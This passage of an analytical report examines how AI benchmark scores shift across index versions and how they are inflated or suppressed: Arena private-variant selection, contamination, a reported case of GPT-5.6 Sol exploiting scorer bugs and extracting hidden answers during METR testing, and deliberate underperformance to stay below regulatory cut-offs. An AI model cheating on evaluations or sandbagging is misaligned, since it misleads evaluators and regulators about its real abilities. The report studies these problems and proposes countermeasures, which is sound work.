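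A count of leading laboratories can shrink in the same way. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50. On version 4.3, only Anthropic and OpenAI had one, even though Meta had released a better model in the meantime.

These changes affected ranks less, but some ranks still shifted. MiMo-V2.5-Pro was 2.3 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro in early June, but Artificial Analysis (2026) put it two points behind on version 4.1. The June copy doesn't give the models' effort settings, so a difference in settings may explain part of this shift. The gaps between models also changed. Astra was four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.2 and six ahead on version 4.3, a few days later. One of the two new tests in version 4.3 was Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra beat Sol by 19.2 percentage points. That test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 1.9 of the six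 points.

Even routine maintenance of a benchmark can move a model across a nearby cut-off. Version 4.1.1 mainly replaced the AI models that mark the answers and updated the tasks in one test. Artificial Analysis reported that most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

### Translating the cut-off

The obvious fix is to work out which score on the new version is equivalent to 55 on the old one. Examiners have long done this by repeating a small set of old questions in each new paper. If this year's candidates do as well as last year's on the repeated questions but worse on the rest, the new paper must be harder, so the examiners adjust the scores.

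Overlapping tasks work less well for AI. An anchor question has to stay secret for years and remain neither too easy nor too hard. Models improve so quickly that a question that separated the leaders in one version may be trivial in the next. Artificial Analysis also left very little overlap between versions. According to the version history in its methodology, only one of the nine tests in June's version 4.1, AA-Omniscience, is still in version 5.0.1, and it has been revised. Three others have successors with similar names but different tasks.

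Models can link the versions instead, because a released model, unlike a class of students, learns nothing between one test and the next. Four models in the table have scores on both the summer versions and version 4.3. The three strongest lost 12, 10 and 12 points, an average of 11.3, which would turn 55 into about 44. But MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the weakest, lost 16, so weaker models seem to have lost more. A straight line fitted to all four turns 55 into about 42.

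GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra both score 42 on version 4.3. They count as frontier models under the second translation but not the first, and both methods are defensible. More linking models near the cut-off would narrow the range. To avoid an argument, a drafter should name the linking models and the method before anyone knows who would benefit.

A blogger who writes as datamager tried to do this for the whole history of the index, after noticing that its top score had fallen from 69 to 61 while the models improved. Like the Epoch index, the method estimates a difficulty for each benchmark, but it keeps old models' scores fixed permanently. It puts OpenAI's o1 at 1,200, GPT-5 at 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,900. If every model scores 15% on a hard new test, the calculation raises its estimate of the test's difficulty and leaves the models' existing scores unchanged.

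Adding new tests across four versions of the index did not change the old scores, but this isn't evidence for the method, because the method keeps old scores fixed. A more relevant check was measuring old models again using only a new set of tests. The results came within 1% of their earlier scores, whereas the same change of version had moved the published scores by 30% on average. The close match is encouraging, but datamager hasn't published the code. Any link of this kind also assumes that the old and new tests measure the same ability. If an index moves from science questions to office work, a translated score of 55 still marks the same place in the order of the linking models, but it no longer describes the same skills.

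### Old models and old versions

Running old models on the new tests avoids the need to translate scores between versions. It also lets a rule based on a reference model stay in use when the tests change. "At least as good as GPT-5.6 Sol" meant a score of 59 in July and 47 in September, and Claude Opus 5 met it on both versions. Reweighting can still reverse the order of two models, as it did with MiMo and DeepSeek, but a general fall in scores doesn't make the rule harder to meet.

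Rerunning models is expensive. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, a run of Claude Fable 5.1 cost an average of $7.63 per task, according to Artificial Analysis, and the current version has more than 5,000 tasks and questions. Testers therefore tend to rerun only the models people still ask about. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress, stopped using the index in November 2026 because version 5 covered only the newest models and the chart could no longer go back to 2023.

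Old models can also become unavailable. In June, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first while noting that nobody could use it at the time. Open-weight models are safer reference models, since no company can withdraw every copy.

The alternative is to freeze the test. A contract could require "at least 55 on version 4.1.1", and Claude Opus 5 would always meet it. But somebody has to keep running that version on new models. Epoch AI keeps the old FrontierMath results online, listed separately. Artificial Analysis replaces its published scores with each new version, so datamager had to recover earlier leaderboards from the Internet Archive. A frozen test also keeps its mistakes, and it stops distinguishing between models once they score near the maximum. Freezing suits a contract for one product over a year or two much better than a law that should still make sense in ten years.

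### Revising on a schedule

Companies can plan around changes if they know when to expect them. The proposal for the EU would revise its benchmarks and cut-off every six months, and an annual cycle would give more notice. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's creators decide at the outset when to revise or retire it, for instance once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable.

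Progress doesn't keep to such a timetable. At the average pace of those eight months on SWE-bench Pro, the best score would rise by 43 points between two six-monthly revisions. Nor can an audit that finds a third of the tasks broken reasonably wait until the next one. Artificial Analysis deliberately held back updates during the summer to keep its index stable through several major launches, then decided that models were moving too fast to wait for version 5. Four versions of the index began in September. (The record for brevity belongs to version 2.1, which lasted from 5 to 6 August 2025.)

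Forecasts of saturation help only a little, because an index can drop a test while scores are still far below its ceiling. In the summer of 2026, datamager predicted when the top models would pass 90% on each test in the index, and expected scores on τ³-Banking and SciCode to stay below that mark until after 2028. Artificial Analysis dropped τ³-Banking in September and SciCode in October. It replaced τ³-Banking with a test that covers a wider range of business work.

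A workable compromise is to separate urgent corrections from other changes. The tester would fix a wrong answer key at once and publish both scores, while new tests and new weights would wait for the scheduled date. During an overlap of some months, models could qualify under either version, so that no company gains or loses a legal status overnight. Running two versions side by side costs more, and a company can choose the version that suits it during the overlap.

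### Hiding the tasks

Private tasks slow one cause of change, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index based on private questions or answers from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in 4.2 and 45% in 4.3.

Secrecy doesn't stop saturation, though. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, perhaps because developers learn what kind of task to prepare for without seeing the tasks. Their sample contained only eight private benchmarks, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Even if secrecy helps, a model that has really become good at the work will reach the top of a hidden test too.

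Hidden tasks are also harder for outsiders to check. Nearly all of FrontierMath's problems were private, and the benchmark had been in use for more than a year before anyone discovered how many were wrong. Faults can be hard to establish in public tasks too. Anyone could inspect SWE-bench Verified, but establishing its faults still took a large paid review. Some developers may also have access to private tasks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI discloses. A regulator that relies on hidden tasks would need an independent reviewer who can see all of them, and would need to know which developers can see any.

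## How scores are pushed up or held down

A company with a new model wants to show its customers a high score, but it may want to show a regulator a low one. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores. Under the benchmark cut-off proposed for the EU AI Act, however, a high score would bring extra duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest choosing benchmarks that companies already use to compare leading models, so a result in a launch post could also decide a model's legal class.

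Suppose a model would average 42% on GPQA Diamond over many runs, single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the cut-off is 40%. If a company runs the test ten times, the best run will score about 46.5% on average and the worst about 37.5%. The company could advertise the best run and send the worst to the regulator without falsifying any answers.

### The best of ten

The 4.5 points on either side come from how far the best of several scores tends to be above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. A single score has a 6.2% chance of landing at least that far above the average, while the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.938^10, or about 47%.

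Developers can select in the same way among the unreleased variants they enter on Arena. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points from luck alone. The next table shows how far the best variant's measured rating exceeds the average variant's true rating. The last two columns assume that the variants' true ratings also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

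| Variants tested | Expected best, in standard deviations | Lift if the variants are identical | Lift if they differ | Part of that lift that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 12 points | 11 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7 | 24 | 22 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 47 | 43 |

The lift from identical variants is entirely luck and fades as more people vote. Most of the lift is permanent when the variants differ, because the developer has found one that Arena's voters prefer. Even the smaller effect matters near the top of the board, where seven points separated first place from second in November 2026.

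### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of letting a few large companies exploit this. They drew on about 2 million battles and records of 243 models from 42 developers. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Arena removes private variants from the data it publishes. To find them, researchers ran a script on the site from January to March 2025 that collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. The researchers also found ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

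These counts are approximate. Some attributions rest on one or two of a model's answers about who trained it, and such answers can be wrong. Several models that the researchers attribute to Arena itself gave answers naming OpenAI as the company that trained them. Meta's total may be unusually high because the three months included the preparations for Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues cite rapid changes in first place as weaker evidence that the practice was older. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a second Google model took first place a day later. A week is too short to develop a new model, so they infer that Google had been testing several at once.

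#### A simulated gain of 100 points

To estimate the benefit, the researchers simulated variants by drawing ratings from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and kept the highest rating in each set. In their summary of the findings, they report that ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points, but in an appendix they report an increase of 50 points for 20 variants.

Arena replied, correctly, that the researchers had chosen the spread of the bell curve arbitrarily and that the spread determines the result. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 100/1.54, or 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. On Arena's scale, a 65-point lead means winning 59% of votes, which is a large standard deviation for versions of the same model.

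The two sides' estimates are much closer for the part of the lift that comes from luck. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the paper's appendix gives a lift of 17.7 points. That figure relies on the approximation √(2 ln N), which overstates the expected maximum, and the exact calculation gives 14.3. Arena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

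#### Two experiments on the live board

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues also submitted a small model of their own, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had done about equally well in their internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them.

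For the first pair, Arena gives intervals of about ±27 points for the higher score and about ±20 for the lower, which it puts at 1,054. With that much uncertainty, two identical models would differ by about 14 points on average, so a gap of 15 or 17 is unsurprising. Arena cites this in defence of its ratings, but the same uncertainty also supports the researchers' argument that a developer who may keep the higher score benefits from chance.

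The 38-point gap in the second pair is probably too large to be luck alone, if those scores were about as uncertain. Two draws from a bell curve lie 1.13 standard deviations apart on average, so a 38-point gap would suggest a standard deviation of about 34 points and a gain of about 52 points from choosing the best of ten variants. This is a guess from one pair, but it is the only estimate based on real votes. It is about half the simulated figure.

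Even 52 points overstates the gain from private testing, because the calculation compares the best variant with an average one. Without private testing, a developer would still choose a variant using its own benchmarks, and would usually pick a better-than-average one.

#### Whether selection is a fault

Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any large gain must come from a real improvement. Under the table's assumptions this is mostly right, since 29 of the 32 points gained by testing ten variants are real. But those points measure only what Arena's voters like. Someone who reads the leaderboard as a ranking of general capability will overrate a developer who tested 27 variants to learn what voters like, relative to one who tested a single variant.

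The dispute about fairness is harder to settle. Arena replies that it published its policy on private testing in March 2024, that any developer could have models tested privately, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Even if all of this is true, small laboratories could still be at a disadvantage, because few of them have 27 variants to test.

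Arena's dispute with the paper over the share of open models was largely about labels. Arena objected that the paper put that share at 8.8% of the board, while Arena's own figures showed 40.9%. The paper attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight models, whose developers release the model but attach more restrictions. The two categories total 38.6%.

#### What Arena changed

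The paper ends with five recommendations. Arena adopted some of them, at least in part, according to its policy of April 2026.

| Recommendation | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no retraction | Arena sends the results to the developer privately, and the developer may withdraw a variant |
| Cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap, only the limits of Arena's system |
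| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No quota |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty | Roughly equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models and a correction in the ratings |
| List every retired model | A public list |

The last change addresses a complaint that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models while listing only 47 as retired. In the researchers' simulation, retiring one of four models halfway through, while the mix of prompts was changing, reordered the ranking.

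Arena also changed how it treats votes from the testing period. It used to list a model once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. If a developer picked the best of ten identical variants at that point, the score would be about 12 points too high. Another 2,000 votes would halve the error. In its reply, Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until the model had those 2,000 fresh votes, but only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its 2026 policy, Arena marks the scores of all privately tested models as provisional, but it no longer specifies how many fresh votes are enough.

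That deals well with luck but doesn't address selection for voters' tastes. Publishing the number of variants beside each score would help with both, because readers could then discount the scores themselves.

### The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta ranked

Voters had rated a model that Meta entered as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, but in April 2025 Meta released a different version of Maverick for anyone to download.

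Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could judge the answers for themselves, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and announced a policy change.

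Releasing the best-scoring of many variants is a different problem from submitting a customized model. A developer who tests 27 variants and releases the winner has an inflated score, but the score belongs to a model that people can use. In the Maverick case, users couldn't download the model that had earned the score, so the score was little evidence of how well the version they could download would perform.

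Arena's current rules require a developer that wants a model scored before its public launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it has tested the public version. The rule depends on somebody noticing a difference, because a company can change the model behind an online service without changing the name.

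### Rigged votes

People can also inflate a rating by voting dishonestly. Singh and colleagues didn't investigate this, but they cite several studies which found that a determined group could identify anonymous models from their answers and then vote for a favourite at low cost. Arena's defences include checks for automated voting, limits on votes from one internet address and filters for suspicious patterns. Singh and colleagues add that Arena tells developers when a private test begins and under which code name, which could help anyone who wanted to cheat.

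Few votes are needed. If a model has 10,000 votes and has won half of them against evenly matched opponents, about 300 extra wins would raise its score by ten points. Ten points is more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026. It is unknown whether anyone has done this on a large scale. The published studies show that it is possible, but outsiders can't check how often it happens because Arena releases only part of its data, after filtering.

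### Contamination and tuning to the test

Contamination, in which test questions or answers end up in the training data, is the simplest way for a score on a benchmark with fixed answers to rise without any gain in ability. It can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where people discuss public benchmarks and post solutions. A subtler way is to tune the model to the test without training on its questions. A developer can train on tasks that resemble the benchmark, or keep whichever version of the model scores best on it.

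Testers look for contamination in several ways:

- They search the training data for the test questions. Usually only the developer can do this, and a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations.
- They give the model part of a task and see whether it can supply the rest from memory, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.
- They compare scores on tasks published before and after the model's training data ended.
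- They write new tasks of the same kind and look for a drop.

New tasks are the best check, because they also expose tuning, but many are needed. Suppose Ash repairs 82% of the 200 public faults in the toy benchmark and 74% of 200 new ones, while Birch goes from 78% to 77%. Birch's steady score suggests that the new faults are little harder than the public ones, which leaves about seven points of Ash's drop unexplained. The standard error of that figure is nearly six points, so luck could easily account for it. With 2,000 faults in each set, the standard error would be under two points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation.

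#### Practising on Arena's prompts

Developers can partly prepare for Arena's prompts, even though these change constantly, because users repeat themselves. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 prompts that Cohere's models had received through Arena and found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A developer with a large sample of one month's prompts therefore has a fair idea of the next month's. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received roughly a fifth of all Arena data.

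To see how much such data could help, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data from Arena. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
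| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while general knowledge didn't improve. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. That is a good reason not to assume the gain would be the same size on the live leaderboard. Under Arena's formula, the same increase against the same opponent would be worth about 205 points, and nobody has demonstrated a gain close to that with human votes.

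Some of the gain may also be a real improvement. Training on real conversations might make a model better at answering people, which a general-knowledge exam wouldn't measure. The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that a model can score much higher on an Arena-style test without gaining knowledge.

#### Open-weight and closed models

The studies that measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones suggest that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open-weight models more. In CAISI's May 2026 tests, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was much further behind GPT-5.5 on an unpublished software test than on the public SWE-bench Verified.

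The private test was harder, which could have widened the gap by itself. The S-shaped curve behind Epoch's index gives a rough idea of how much. On the public test, where GPT-5.5 scored 81% and V4 Pro 74%, the distance between the two models is

ln(0.81/0.19) − ln(0.74/0.26) = 0.40

GPT-5.5 scored 78% on the private test. If V4 Pro had trailed it by the same distance there, V4 Pro would have scored about 70%, but it scored 44%. The private test's greater difficulty therefore accounts for about 8 of the 34 points, unless the same difference in capability changes scores nearly four times as much on that test.

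That leaves a large unexplained gap, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on the answers. Its developers may have trained it on similar public tasks, or the private test may have needed skills that SWE-bench Verified barely tests. The comparison also covers only one pair of models. Closed models can train on test answers too, as their recall of SWE-bench solutions showed. A narrow lead or miss on a public test is therefore weaker evidence about frontier status than the same result on an unpublished one, especially when one model is open-weight and the other closed.

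### When a model exploits the scorer

A model can also raise its score during the test by exploiting a fault in the scoring software instead of using the skill being tested. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that stated the expected answer.

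The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both. If the cut-off were 40 hours, a working week, Sol would fail under the first rule and pass under the other two.

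A smaller example shows how the rules diverge. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails six.

- If cheating counts as failure, it scores 6 out of 20, or 30%.
- If cheating counts as success, it scores 14 out of 20, or 70%.
- If the testers discard the eight tasks, it scores 6 out of 12, or 50%.

Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate of what the model can do without cheating, but it may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those eight tasks properly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it didn't use. Discarding the attempts avoids bias only if cheating is unrelated to task difficulty. If the model mostly cheats on tasks it can't otherwise solve, the remaining tasks are easier and the score comes out too high. In Sol's case, discarding also left METR with no data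 for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval is so wide.

The usual rule seems the best default for a claim that a model can do a certain kind of work. It is less suitable for a safety team, which needs to know the most the model could do and would count skill at breaking out of a test's constraints as a finding. It is better to close the loophole and run the task again. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a clearer prompt might recover some of the lost data.

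METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, it still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

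Sol cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught other incidents, so METR thought that any more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR would worry more about a later model that hardly ever seemed to cheat, because it might only have become better at avoiding detection.

### Holding a score down

A developer that wants a low score can get one without changing the model, by using a poor harness, allowing too few steps or leaving out tools the model needs. Hobbhahn and colleagues call this strategic underelicitation. The model still has the ability, and anyone who tests it properly will find it.

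Or the developer can change the model, by training it to do worse on every benchmark or on the one that lowers the total most. The proposal's screening steps would make this easier, because a low score on MMLU-Pro alone ends the testing. A better harness won't expose this kind of deliberate underperformance, since the model now gives wrong answers to those questions in any set-up. (A model may also score below its ability because of tendencies it picked up in training, without its developer intending it.)

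The line between hiding an ability and removing it is not always clear. If a company leaves virology papers out of its training data, its model will score lower on virology tests and may also be safer. But if a little extra training on unrelated questions restores the score, the ability was probably only hidden.

#### The proposed countermeasures

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several defences for the EU's benchmarks.

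The proposal would have the regulator prescribe the test conditions in detail. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the model would reason step by step, see no worked examples and take the whole test three times, with the average as its score. A developer could not then submit the worst of ten runs. This approach works well for question-and-answer tests. For tests of longer tasks that use tools, the proposal asks only for a basic harness with a few standard tools, so a developer has more room to do a bad job.

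If the regulator obtained a much better score with the methods the company claimed to have used, the regulator's score would count. This rule would expose a company that misreported its testing, but not one that openly used a weak method, because the regulator would repeat that method and get the same low score. The rule therefore depends on the prescribed test conditions being good.

Companies would also be forbidden to train on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers might reveal a breach. As with contamination, a ban on training on the exact questions would not prevent training on similar ones.

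A hidden test set is probably the most useful of the suggested checks because it can reveal both inflated and suppressed scores. A model that scores 80% on the public questions and 65% on hidden ones of equal difficulty was probably trained on the public questions or similar ones. If the scores are reversed, someone probably held down the public score. A developer that lowered the model's ability across the whole subject would avoid detection, but would have a worse product to sell.

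#### Would reputation stop them?

The study's most general defence rests on that last point. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that because customers use the same benchmarks to choose a model, a company that trains its model to score low or tests it badly will look as if it has built a poor one. They offer no evidence of how strong this deterrent is, and it seems to work in some cases and fail in others.

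Commercial pressure should deter a company from holding down its scores when it would need a large drop on a well-known test. No developer that spends heavily to lead the market will want to publish scores typical of last year's models. Independent testers strengthen this deterrent. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run many benchmarks themselves, so a company that reported a low score to the regulator would risk someone else publishing a much higher one.

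The deterrent is weak near the cut-off. In the study's data, Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11 against a cut-off of 0.99. A model with that score could fall below the cut-off by losing about 3.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond (seven or eight questions), which is about one standard error. Customers would hardly notice the difference, but it would determine whether the company had to assess systemic risks.

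Concern for its reputation also won't deter a company from submitting a low score if it can show customers a higher one. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on which of two legitimate harnesses the testers used. A company with two such scores could advertise the higher one and submit the lower one, describe both accurately, and lose no customers.

Companies have both commercial and regulatory reasons to want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Few customers choose a model for its skill at troubleshooting work with viruses, and a low score makes the product look safer. The EU's code of practice strengthens the incentive by allowing lighter treatment of "similarly safe or safer" models. Only outside testing can provide a check on this incentive.

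Companies want to impress customers with high scores, so a regulator could count the highest score a company has published anywhere for a given model and benchmark, unless the company can show that the result came from contamination or from a set-up that no customer could use. A company that wanted a low score to count would then have to avoid advertising a higher one. The regulator would still have to run the tests whose results companies never advertise.
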